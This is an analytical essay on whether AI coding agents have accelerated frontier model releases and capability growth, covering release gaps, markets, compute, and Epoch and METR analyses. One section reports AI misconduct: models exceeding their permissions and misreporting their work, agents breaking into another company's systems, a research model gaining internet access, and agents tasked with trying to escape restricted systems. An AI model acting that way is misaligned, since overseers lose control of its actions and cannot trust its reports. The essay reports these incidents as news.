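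Averages over short windows are even less reliable. As of 21 September 2026, the average gap between Anthropic's Opus and Fable releases since Fable 5 was 42 days. It fell to 35 when Opus 5.5 came out the next day, and was back up to 38 by 9 November. OpenAI's gaps since GPT-5 range from 28 to 98 days, with a standard deviation of about 24, so an average of three gaps can easily be off by two weeks by chance. Sullivan's change from 46 to 51 days is far too small to count as a real slowdown.

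Dating a model from its preview instead of its general release can reverse a trend. OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on 26 June 2026 (Willison, 2026) and to everyone 13 days later, on 9 July. For the six OpenAI models that Sullivan probably counted, the average gap between releases rises from 44 days in the first half of the year to 51 in the second if GPT-5.6 is dated from its general release. If it is dated from its preview, it counts in the first half, and the average gap drops from 49 days to 44.

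A suspension can also make a model's release date ambiguous. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 after its launch and, according to its *Newsroom*, restored access worldwide on 1 July. Using the later date lengthens the gap after Opus 4.8 from 12 days to 34 and shortens the next gap by the same amount. The average over the whole sequence stays the same because it depends only on the first and last dates and the number of models, so averages over long sequences are safer to use than individual gaps.

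### What holds under every reasonable rule

A comparison over a longer period requires counting old and new releases by the same rule. For Anthropic, the table below counts models that were the company's most capable at release. This includes some Sonnet models, because in 2024 and 2025 a Sonnet was at times stronger than the latest Opus. For OpenAI, the table counts the main models that SwiftAlerts names for the earlier period and the sequence of models starting with GPT-5 for the later one.

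| Developer and period | Average gap | With a broader rule |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2024 to February 2025 | 181 days | – |
| Anthropic, February to November 2025 | 68 days | – |
| Anthropic, November 2025 to November 2026 | 58 days | 44 days with both lines |
| OpenAI, May 2024 to August 2025 | 150 days | 75 days with the GPT-4o updates |
| OpenAI, August 2025 to November 2026 | 67 days | 58 days with GPT-5.3-Codex |

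Neither developer is slower now than in 2024 under any of these rules, but how much faster OpenAI has become depends on what counts as a release. Counting only models with new names, OpenAI now releases main models more than twice as often as it did before GPT-5. Including the three GPT-4o updates, the gap between releases has only shrunk from 75 days to 67. Those updates were probably smaller than the average numbered release today, so the real speedup should be somewhere between the two. Anthropic's first figure may also be too high if the company updated models without renaming them.

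Whole-number generations have also come closer together, but they are still more than a year apart. Claude 4 followed Claude 3 after 448 days, and Claude 5 followed Claude 4 after 383. GPT-5 followed GPT-4 after 877 days, and GPT-6 followed GPT-5 after 392. These figures cover only two gaps per company, and each company decides which models get a new whole number.

Anthropic and OpenAI have each replaced their top model about every two months since late 2025, and that interval has not clearly shrunk at either company. However, each company now sells more strong models at once. Mollick was therefore right that both companies release models more often than they used to, but the further acceleration he expected from AI that helps to build AI is visible only if each company's second line is also counted (Opus alongside Fable at Anthropic, and Sol alongside Astra at OpenAI).

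The timing fits poorly with the idea that coding agents shortened the wait for each new model. The largest drop in Anthropic's wait between models, from 181 days to 68, began in February 2025, the month Claude Code came out, when work on that spring's models must already have been under way. Most of the eightfold rise in merged code came later, while the average gap between top models fell by only about ten more days. Faster coding may still have helped Anthropic run a second line of models without slowing the first, but that increase in output wouldn't show up in a count of releases from a single line.

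## What besides coding tools sets release dates?

新智元 attributes the frequent releases of 2026 to AI's growing role in building AI. It cites the share of Anthropic's research and development that Claude leads, which passed 12% in May and 22% in July and reached 26% in August. The gaps between Opus releases shortened only slightly over the same period. The effect could be delayed, since work on a model begins months before its release. But developers also have reasons to release models often, or to hold them back, that have little to do with how fast their staff write code.

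### Cheaper versions of one model

A developer can release new models by repeating the post-training on one base model, or by applying the methods behind a large model to a smaller one that costs less to run. As Sullivan points out, frequent releases therefore don't necessarily mean the underlying technology is improving faster.

In July 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 as three models at once, according to News Anyway's *AI Lab Product Releases Accelerate* (2026). Sol was the flagship, Terra was for everyday use, and Luna was the cheap option. GPT-6 Astra also got cheaper versions, Sol and Luna, in September. When Anthropic released Opus 5.5, its executive Mike Krieger promised Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 within weeks. Sometimes two releases are the same model. TecAdmin reports that Mythos 5.2 is Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology.

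If variants explain the pace, the cheaper models should multiply while the main ones keep their old intervals, whereas faster coding should bring the main models out sooner too. OpenAI's autumn releases seem to fit the first explanation better. OpenAI released three versions of Sol (6, 6.1 and 6.2) between 22 September and 17 November, or one every 28 days, while customers waited 75 days for a new Astra. That wait was partly due to a cancelled release, discussed below. Google's Flash line of fast, cheap models had reached version 3.8 by 2 September, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, from February, was still Google's top model.

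Noah Faro, who leads technology at the startup Farsight, told CNBC that most of the updates from Anthropic, Meta and Google in the first week of September were upgrades to existing models. IT之家's *科技巨头密集更新AI模型，“模型疲劳”问题凸显* (2026) summarises the CNBC report in Chinese.

Developers rarely disclose which releases share a base model, which makes further analysis hard. GPT-6.2 Astra's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends, is 18 May 2026, and GPT-6.2 Sol's is 1 June, so Sol is probably not just a smaller copy of Astra. Coding agents may also partly explain why there are so many variants, since each variant needs test software, code to run it efficiently and changes to the apps.

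### Customers and investors

Arnal Dayaratna, who follows software development at the research firm IDC, doubts that self-improving AI systems explain the pace of releases. He told Sullivan that any acceleration comes from a better understanding of market demand and from the pressure of open models, which anyone can download. Arun Chandrasekaran of Gartner, another research firm, says developers time releases to keep market share, win business customers or shape investors' expectations.

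OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told CNBC in September that everyone was updating faster partly because people had come back from their summer holidays. That week, Anthropic updated Fable on Tuesday, Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 and Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash on Wednesday, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on Thursday.

Ahmed Abbasi, a professor at the University of Notre Dame, told CNBC that the timing of the releases was no coincidence, and a rough calculation supports him. If four developers each released an update on one random working day in every 21, all four releases would fall within the same three working days about once in 12 years. The end of the holidays could bunch releases together even if no company was watching its rivals, as Altman suggests. But Faro says companies can also guess each other's plans from industry gossip and how much cloud computing power is available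 to rent.

Prices are clearer evidence of rivalry, because faster coding gives developers no reason to match each other's prices. On 9 November Anthropic cut the price of its top model from $10 to $8 per million input tokens and from $50 to $40 per million output tokens. Eight days later OpenAI cut Astra's prices to the same amounts. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* already compares the new model with Fable 5.2. Google was selling Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon at half price until the end of November.

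Model developers have reason to worry about losing customers. Vercel runs a gateway that connects applications to models from many developers, so it can see when customers switch. In its November 2026 data, a model's use peaked within four weeks of launch and had a "half-life" of about six weeks, according to TechRadar's *Teams are moving to new models* (2026). More than half of the requests to language models went to models less than two months old, compared with fewer than three in ten before. Clubic's *Les nouveaux modèles deviennent obsolètes en seulement six semaines, selon Vercel* adds that three in four teams using a model had moved to another within a month of its peak. Six in ten of those that switched also changed developer.

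These customers are not typical, because people use a gateway partly to make switching easy, as Clubic notes. Frequent releases also cause some of the switching, since customers can move to a new model every month only if new models keep coming out. Still, large sums are at stake. Anthropic took at least 61% of spending on the gateway every month from December to August, according to TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*. In the November report, its share was about 32%. OpenAI's share rose from about 9% to 15% over the whole period, so most of the share Anthropic lost went to other developers.

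The same data suggest a commercial reason for Anthropic to run two strong model lines at once. In August, nine in ten teams that had been using Fable 5 used it less, and more of them moved to Opus 5 than to any other model. Opus 5 cost about half as much per token. Without Opus 5, some of that spending would probably have gone to a competitor. Faster coding may have made the second line easier to build, but Anthropic had good reason to want one anyway.

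Investors add to the pressure. In June 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were both aiming for a possible stock market listing in the autumn, according to Info-Tech Research Group. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at PitchBook, told Sullivan that each had to show before listing that its spending on computing and research produces repeated improvements, not just a single success. OpenAI later postponed its listing to 2027 but still released GPT-6.2 Astra days before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading, which suggests that pressure from the listing was not the main cause. However, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI was also raising private money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, so it still had investors to impress.

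Competition can move a finished model's release a few weeks earlier or later, but it can't produce the model. To release more often year after year, a developer has to build faster, make each release a smaller improvement, test less or spend more.

### Money and computing power

A developer with enough chips can train two models at the same time, and with enough staff it can give each product line its own team. If these resources explain the pace of releases, releases should become more frequent when new computing capacity arrives and less frequent when serving customers takes chips away from research, even if coding speed stays the same.

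OpenAI had such a shortage in March 2025, when a new image feature brought ChatGPT a million new users in an hour. Altman said the company had to borrow computing power from its research division and slow the release of new features, according to *The Era of Subsidized AI Model Usage is Over* (2026), from the investment newsletter UncoverAlpha. Writing code faster would not have supplied more chips. Anthropic was also under strain in March 2026, when it had five major outages, but it released Opus 4.7 in April, 70 days after the previous version and about the same interval as before. An overloaded service doesn't necessarily delay the next model if the developer doesn't divert chips from training.

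Anthropic has since been paying SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power, News Anyway reports. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, privately questioned whether her company could fund future computing contracts unless revenue grew faster, according to Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026). New models can bring in revenue quickly. GPT-6 Astra accounted for a third of spending on OpenAI's models through Vercel's gateway within two days of joining it. Chips and competition are therefore linked, because a developer needs revenue from new models to pay for the chips that train later ones.

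More computing power is a plausible cause of the faster releases since 2024, but its effect is hard to separate from that of coding agents because both grew at the same time. Gartner expects worldwide AI spending to reach $2.59 trillion in 2026, 47% more than in 2025, with over half going to infrastructure. A proper test would require data on how many chips and people were used for each model, which developers mostly keep secret.

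### Models that had to wait

Safety work and government decisions also affected release dates in 2026.

| Developer | What stopped or waited | When | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Access to Claude Fable 5 | After launch on 9 June, until 1 July | US government directive |
| OpenAI | Some training of models intended for release | Two weeks, announced 18 August | Hugging Face incident and Astra's possible cyber abilities |
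| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements |
| Anthropic | Training of unreleased models | Several weeks, disclosed around 1 September | Two incidents reported in late July |
| OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October | A research model gained internet access |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October, then cancelled | Exceeding its authority and misreporting its work |

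OpenAI's August pause applied to reinforcement learning, the part of post-training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the July incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, and early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's safety policy. Work on customer-facing products continued during the pause, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the pause covered some of Astra's training, but the large run that restarted on 28 August was for later versions.

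A White House official said that OpenAI had told the administration it planned to delay Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The model still came out on 3 September, 56 days after GPT-5.6 Sol, a shorter gap than OpenAI's average of 67 days. If the pause delayed Astra by the full two weeks, the gap would have been 42 days without it.

The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra had a larger effect. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that, in tests, the model sometimes exceeded its permissions and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between making the model keep going when a task became difficult and preventing that persistence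 from leading to unauthorised actions. Fixing this requires changing the model's behaviour and testing it again, so faster coding only partly helps.

If OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Astra on 15 October and still released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, the average gap between its main models since GPT-5.5 would be 52 days instead of 69, and OpenAI would seem to be speeding up. Its decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra for safety reasons may therefore have hidden a real acceleration in development. However, GPT-6.2 Astra may be largely a repaired GPT-6.1 Astra, in which case OpenAI would have had less to release in November.

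The repair was incomplete. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that the new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. That resembles one of the reasons for cancelling the earlier version. OpenAI may have judged the remaining problem mild enough, or its new safeguards strong enough, to release the models, but a rival's new flagship and a funding round also gave it reasons not to wait much longer.

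Pauses in training don't necessarily interrupt releases, because a company can release a model that has finished training while work on its successors is paused. Going by the dates in ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI's pause began around 20 September, and GPT-6 Sol and Luna came out on the 22nd. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic also paused training for several weeks that summer, yet it released Fable 5.1 on 1 September and Opus 5.5 three weeks later. The gap before Fable 5.1 was 84 days and the gap before Fable 5.2 was 69, so the pause may have delayed Fable 5.1, but two gaps are too few to tell.

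Coding agents can affect these delays too. During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its restricted systems, then fixed the flaws they found. Much of that work was programming, so agents probably shortened the pause. Faster development can also create the need for a pause. In its August post, OpenAI said that rapid progress in its internal research had made its work on safeguards more urgent.

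A government can stop a model even after release. Gartner (2026) describes the abrupt shutdown of a commercial model in June on a US government directive, which it calls the first large-scale use of export control law against a commercial AI model. The model was evidently Fable 5, given the date. The following month, Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch — and bigger departure* said the only important question about a new model had lately been whether the Trump administration would let anyone use it. Better coding tools could not have shortened Anthropic's wait for the government's permission.

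### Google and Meta as comparisons

A rough comparison between developers suggests that the share of AI-written code does not alone determine how often a company releases models. Google reports a share of 75%, close to Anthropic's 80%, but SwiftAlerts saw no acceleration in Google's releases before the spring of 2026.

This is weak evidence against the coding explanation. Google's company-wide 75% may not describe the team that builds Gemini, and the companies differ in other ways. Anthropic and OpenAI, the two that SwiftAlerts found to be accelerating, were also the two preparing to go public. Google has been public since 2004, and it can offer a new model to people who already use Search. The pattern would look much the same if investors set the pace and coding tools had no effect.

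Google's four Gemini 4 releases in October and November weaken the argument that the company can't release models quickly, but they provide little evidence about the effect of coding tools. According to TecAdmin, the models differ by price and purpose: Carbon is the most capable, Neon offers similar quality at higher speed, Argon uses fewer tokens than Carbon, and Hydrogen replaces the cheap Flash line. This looks more like one generation released in stages than four separate advances. Google also gave Carbon to cyber defenders in late October before its general release on 10 November, so the release date depended partly on safety. Even counting both Argon and Carbon, Google replaced its top model only every 132 days on average between February and November, about half as often as Anthropic or OpenAI.

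SwiftAlerts described Meta as declining in June, but by early September Meta had released four versions of Muse Spark in five months, according to Build Fast with AI's *Muse Spark 1.3 Undercuts GPT-5.6 by 70%* (2026). Meta released a new version every 49 days on average between 8 April and 2 September, more often than OpenAI replaced its main model. Three of the four were numbered updates to the first, and Meta started charging for the model only with version 1.1. Mollick had contrasted two fast developers with the rest, but that contrast was already fading within three months of his post. Coding agents may have begun to help the other developers too, or those developers may have started releasing their models in smaller steps.

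## Has faster coding made the models improve faster?

Capability scores are a more direct test of the effect of coding agents than release dates are. If agents speed up model development, scores should start climbing faster around the time agents came into wide use. Public scores did start climbing faster, but most of a year before that. Anthropic's internal scores, which include unreleased models, show a second acceleration that fits the timing better, but outsiders can check little of the evidence.

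### How Epoch tests for acceleration

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looks for acceleration in four measures. One is the ECI, and another is METR's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. Epoch takes the logarithm of the horizon, so a constant doubling time appears as a straight line. The other two are indexes that Epoch built from mathematics tests and from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write working code.

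Epoch fits eight curves to each measure, ranging from a straight line to a curve that reaches infinity on a particular date. A flexible curve can fit almost any past data, so Epoch judges the curves by how well they predict later scores. It fits each curve to the scores up to some date, checks its forecasts for the following six months, then adds the next observation and repeats.

Epoch also prepares the data in four ways, because the frequency of releases can distort a trend.

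| Version of the data | What it contains | What more frequent releases do to it |
|---|---|---|
| Records | Each model that beat all earlier ones | Busy periods supply more points and weigh more |
| Named releases | Main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Busy periods supply more points and weigh more |
| Daily best | The best score available on each day | The line rises faster while releases become more frequent |
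| Interpolated daily best | The same, with a straight line from each record to the next | Little |

An invented developer whose models improve by a steady 15 points a year illustrates the distortion in the third version. It releases one model at the start of the first year, then one every two months from the start of the second. The best public score stays flat throughout the first year, jumps 15 points at the start of the second, and then rises 2.5 points with each release. Its average is about 21 points higher in the second year than in the first, so progress looks 40% faster than it was. In the third year, the increase in the average drops back to 15 points. Customers got the improvements sooner, but the developer made them at the same speed. Drawing a straight line between releases gives an increase of 15 points in every year.

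Scores contain measurement error, so each additional model is another chance for a lucky result to set a record. This effect is smaller, but interpolation doesn't remove it.

Three of the four measures accelerated, and this held in all four versions of the data, so release frequency doesn't explain it. The best forecasts came from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models (which write out their working at length before answering) and one for the rest. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so Epoch doesn't commit to an exact rate.

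WeirdML V2 was the exception, and a single straight line fit its data best. It gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers haven't focused on in recent training. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change of pace would be hard to detect. The three measures that accelerated rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers, so developers can train models on huge numbers of problems. Epoch warns that progress in other abilities may not have sped up as much.

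In a separate analysis of data up to December 2025, Epoch found that the best ECI score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024. That was about 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of a little under 8 points a year. When Epoch updated the trend in September 2026, it found a rise of 14 points a year since September 2024. If progress had sped up strongly again in 2026, the newer figure should have been higher.

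### The timing

Coding agents can't have caused the first acceleration, in April 2024, because Anthropic didn't launch Claude Code until ten months later. Programmers already had autocomplete and chatbots, but the amount of code each Anthropic engineer merged didn't begin to rise until 2025. Epoch links the acceleration to reasoning models and two changes that arrived with them, heavier use of reinforcement learning and more computing power spent on each answer. Epoch can't separate the effects of the three because they came within a few months of each other.

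As agents became common, ECI scores rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. At the earlier rate of 14 or 15 points a year, Astra would have scored about 165 or 166. This difference of one or two points means little because the uncertainty on a single score spans more than ten points.

Anthropic's public models show a similar pattern. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) notes that Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 ECI points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out alongside Claude Code. In the 15 months between the two releases, Claude went from writing almost none of Anthropic's merged code to over 80% of it, and the models improved by about 13 points a year. However, the pace may have changed within that period. A rate of 9 points a year until October 2025 and 17 afterwards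 would also add up to 16 points by May 2026.

Time horizons appear to offer stronger evidence that coding agents have sped up model improvement. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, they now grow about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. Anthropic gives a doubling time of four months, down from seven. But in Anthropic's own examples, the fastest growth came before its agents were in use. Claude Opus 3 could manage tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, Claude 3.7 Sonnet managed an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 managed 12 hours a year after that. The horizon grew about 22-fold in the first year and eightfold in the second.

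Three models are too few to establish a trend, and the first year includes the switch to reasoning models. Still, the shorter doubling time is no better evidence than the ECI that coding agents sped up progress, because most of the shortening came too early for them to have caused it. The forum post's author expects growth to slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of spending on computing power. A developer can increase a small budget for one kind of training many times over in a year, but once that budget is large, it can grow only about as fast as the developer's total supply of chips.

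### What a steady slope can hide

Agents may be contributing even though the slope is steady, because research usually gets harder as the easy ideas run out. Economists have found this pattern in fields from farming to semiconductors, where steady progress has taken ever more research effort. AI seems to be similar. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that frontier developers' staff grew two- to threefold a year up to 2025 and that the supply of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. The ECI rose in a straight line while these inputs grew that quickly. If hiring or chip purchases had slowed, agents might now be supplying the effort needed to keep the ECI rising at the same rate.

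Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, adds that the effect depends on whether one counts human or machine effort. Each improvement can take more machine computation but less human effort. If human effort was the bottleneck, a developer could then improve its models sooner, even with far more total work per improvement.

This reply explains how agents could matter even if the models' rate of improvement hasn't changed, but it needs evidence that growth in the other inputs has slowed. The staffing estimates end before the period of heaviest agent use. Without newer estimates, a steady rate of improvement is equally consistent with the number of people and chips still growing fast enough to sustain it without agents.

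Saturated tests can also hide an acceleration. Once models answer nearly every question on a benchmark, a much better model can score only slightly higher. This affects an index of many benchmarks less than a single benchmark, because the harder tests still separate the best models. The problem is worse for time horizons. METR could say only that Mythos Preview's time horizon was "at least" 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tasks can measure, so a jump to 20 hours and a jump to 60 might look alike.

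The most convincing reply is that the effect takes time to appear. An OpenAI chart that Willison reproduces shows that the median OpenAI researcher used about $50 worth of agents a day in April 2026, about $150 from June into July, and roughly $600 by late August. Willison guesses that the last rise came because staff had just gained access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. Most of the increase came too late to help build Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September. The effect of the agents used in August can't be tested until the models they helped develop come out.

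The lag can't explain every result that shows no acceleration, though. Claude was writing much of Anthropic's code by the end of 2025, so models from the spring and summer of 2026 should already show some benefit. If the lag is the right explanation, the acceleration should appear first in models that have finished training but aren't available outside the company.

### Naam and Amodei

By September 2026, people were drawing opposite conclusions from these trends. The technology writer Ramez Naam pointed to the lack of acceleration in an essay titled *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* He based this partly on OpenAI's tests of its models on real research tasks, where he sees no improvement. The steady ECI slope also supports his view. OpenAI has since reported that agents finish more of its researchers' everyday tasks alone, but this measures the agents' abilities, which could improve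 for a long time without making the next model arrive sooner.

Anthropic's chief executive held the opposite view. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that since roughly that summer "AI has been advancing drastically faster", mainly because AI was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. He cited OpenAI's and Anthropic's own accounts but didn't say how much faster. A chief executive preparing to sell shares benefits if people believe his product is improving quickly. But Amodei made the claim to argue that the industry should slow down, and he had seen models the public hadn't.

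Two months later, METR's assessment put progress since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, as measured by Anthropic's in-house version of the ECI. According to The Indian Express, METR also found that AI's contribution to the acceleration grew over time. That partly reconciles METR's starting date with Amodei's, which is most of a year later.

This result depends heavily on unreleased models. With only the public models, thezvi concedes, one could argue that Anthropic's scores took a single step up at Mythos and otherwise rose at the old rate. He finds that reading impossible once the chart includes the newer internal models. Continued fast improvement after Mythos is what one would expect if agents take time to affect progress. Anthropic credited the gains it could identify in Mythos Preview to human research, so the step alone was poor evidence that agents had an effect, but the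 several fast-improving models after it are harder to dismiss.

Naam's steady public trend and METR's doubling can both be accurate. METR measured one company's progress against its own past, while Epoch tracks the best score from any company. A developer that starts behind can improve faster than the frontier by catching up. Infobae reports that METR warns Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive than it is. METR also cautions that the index favours tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement. It limits its main conclusion to "well specified tasks", as quoted by KSL.

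Amodei's claim has better support now than when he made it, at least for Anthropic. Naam's reading still fairly describes what the public could see in September. The two will be easier to compare once Anthropic releases the models that produced METR's result, because Epoch can then score them on the same scale as other companies' models. If Anthropic's rate of improvement has doubled and it has already caught up with its rivals, the public trend should begin to steepen.

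### Chips as a limit

METR is confident that Anthropic's acceleration didn't come from faster growth in the computing power it uses to train models. As far as the public evidence goes, that finding is compatible with Tadepalli's argument that research computing explains much of the speed-up. Experiments use most of the total computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch estimate that only 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to final training runs, while the other 90% went to experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a released model.

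Experiments compete for these chips with one another, with the large training runs and, increasingly, with coding agents, which also need chips to run. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must have been tiny at first, but its growth shows that agents take up computing that could otherwise be used for experiments.

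How much a shortage of computing power slows progress depends on whether researchers' labour can substitute for it. Imagine a lab with enough chips for 1,000 experiments a month, whose agents now let it prepare 4,000. If labour is a good substitute, the lab can use its extra effort to design smaller tests, stop failing ones early and analyse results more thoroughly, so that it learns almost as much from 1,000 experiments as it would have from 4,000. If the two are instead complements, the economists' term for inputs that substitute poorly for each other, most of the 4,000 wait in a queue and the faster coding is largely wasted.

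Whitfill and Wu (2025), whose work Cunningham and colleagues summarise, tried to use prices to estimate how easily labs can substitute chips for researchers. If substitution is easy, a lab should shift much of its spending to chips when they become cheaper relative to researchers. The results were inconclusive. One difficulty is that researchers may need bigger experiments as the final models get bigger, and nobody has established how closely experiment size and model size are linked.

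Gundlach and colleagues (2025) give the pessimists another argument. They estimate that better algorithms have cut the computing power needed for the first, large training run by a factor of 1.5 a year at small scale but 2.5 a year at the frontier. Many improvements therefore help only very large models. If that is always true of AI research, agents could discover excellent algorithms and the models would still stagnate until the developer bought more chips. Cunningham and colleagues suggest, less pessimistically, that researchers may have found methods that suit large models because they knew that large models were coming. A lab that couldn't get more chips would then have reason to look for methods that work without them.

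METR saw no evidence that a bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data would stop progress in the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. Anthropic also redacted the analysis behind this conclusion. According to McCandlish's statement in ETV Bharat, METR thinks the pace could by default increase further. However, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* lists chip production and electricity among the things that could stall the trend.

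*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses METR's doubling to estimate how much faster researchers are improving algorithms. Models improve through better algorithms and larger training runs, but because chips are scarce, only algorithmic progress has sped up. If training runs normally account for half of all progress, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. If training runs account for a third, 2.5 times is enough. Cotra allows for a range of 2 to 3 times.

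Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter equally, so with computing power unchanged, labour has to rise by the square of the speedup. Finding them two to three times faster would therefore take 4 to 9 times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the boost to labour has to keep growing to hold the new pace. She estimates that the boost needed today is perhaps tenfold, with wide uncertainty.

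Cotra points out that her tenfold figure is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in October. This match is weaker evidence than it seems, because METR put little trust in those polls and her figure assumes that AI caused the whole doubling. METR attributes only about 80% of the doubling to AI, which would lower the required gain, and a bigger supply of chips for experiments would lower it further. Her calculation still shows that a tenfold gain for individuals could fit with a doubling for the company, because progress also depends heavily on chips and larger training runs.

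### The feedback loop

If better models speed up research, and research produces better models, progress might keep accelerating even without more staff or chips. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration and ask whether it has begun. They focus on algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a developer needs half as much computing power to train a model of the same ability. More efficient algorithms produce better models, which add to the research effort that improves the algorithms.

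Each link has a strength, which economists express as an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing caused by a 1% change in another. Multiplying the strengths gives the condition for self-sustaining acceleration:

(return to research) × (research effort gained from a better model) × (capability gained from better algorithms) > 1

Capability is the easiest link to estimate. Among past models, each doubling of training computing power came with about 4.5 more ECI points. Cunningham and colleagues assume that an algorithm that halves the computing power needed improves a model as much as doubling the chips. On this assumption, a 1% gain in efficiency adds 0.065 points.

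The return to research measures how quickly progress gets harder. By the estimates they use, algorithmic efficiency has tripled each year, and so has the research effort (researchers and chips) devoted to improving it. Because the two have grown in proportion, the return is 1, which means a developer needs 1% more research effort to keep up the same pace after each 1% gain in efficiency.

For the loop to sustain itself, the better model has to supply that extra 1% of research effort. It is only 0.065 points better, so each ECI point must add about 15% to research effort (1 divided by 0.065). Anthropic would meet this condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, a one-point difference, made its research about 15% more productive.

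To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues assume that AI gave engineers no clear benefit when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic's researchers reported a fourfold gain, and Opus 4.8 was 16 points ahead of 3.7 Sonnet. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, while 15% per point would have produced a more than ninefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself.

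The 9% per point is probably too high. Anthropic considers the fourfold estimate an overstatement, and people's output is only one part of research effort. If chips matter as much as people, a fourfold gain in output only doubles total effort, which is about 4% per point. The figures also describe different models, since the survey asked about Mythos Preview and the 16 points are for Opus 4.8. If Mythos Preview would score higher, the gain per point is even smaller.

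The 15% threshold is less certain because it depends on how fast algorithms have been improving, and Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of that rate. The table shows what each estimate would imply for the threshold if research effort still triples every year and the rest of their calculation stays the same.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Gain in effort needed per ECI point |
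|---|---|---|
| 2.5× (first training run, frontier scale) | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3× (first training run, used in the calculation) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5× (all stages of development) | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10× (all stages of development) | 2.1 | 7% |

With the tenfold estimate, 9% would be enough to reverse the conclusion, but 4% would still fall short. Two researchers who co-wrote the paper, writing for METR (2026), call its calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They consider the middle link, from better models to faster research, the most uncertain, and they can't rule out a substantial acceleration.

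The gain per point also seems to be rising, so an average since early 2025 understates its current value. In the October polls, Anthropic's staff reported twice the productivity they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If research effort really doubled, the loop would pass the 15% mark as long as the newer model was less than five ECI points better. If total effort rose only by a factor of 1.4, because chips matter as much as people, the newer model would have to be less than two and a half points better. Polls like these can't settle whether the loop has passed 15%, but they show that small changes in the estimates could change the answer.

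AI can still speed up development when the condition isn't met. The calculation tests whether progress would keep accelerating if staff and chips were held fixed, but in reality both are growing. AI can double a developer's pace and then hold it there, so METR's result and this one can both be right. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using a different model, in which progress can be fast without amplifying itself. A loop can also start to amplify itself in that model before anyone sees progress accelerate.

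Revenue could strengthen the loop, because better models bring in money that pays for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues leave this effect out of their estimate because it works more slowly. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* puts the combined revenue growth of frontier companies, excluding Gemini, at 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annualised eightfold in 2026. Some of that increase comes from Anthropic's growing share of the total. OpenAI has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so combined growth would speed up even if neither company's own growth did.

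An acceleration could also fade for other reasons. Agents may be very good at improving some parts of training and of little use in others, so progress would speed up only until the other parts held it back. Some improvements also have a ceiling. For example, software that already gets half of the possible work out of each chip can at most double in speed. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare agents to robots picking apples, following observers' remarks that agents have so far made only the easy improvements, the "low-hanging fruit".

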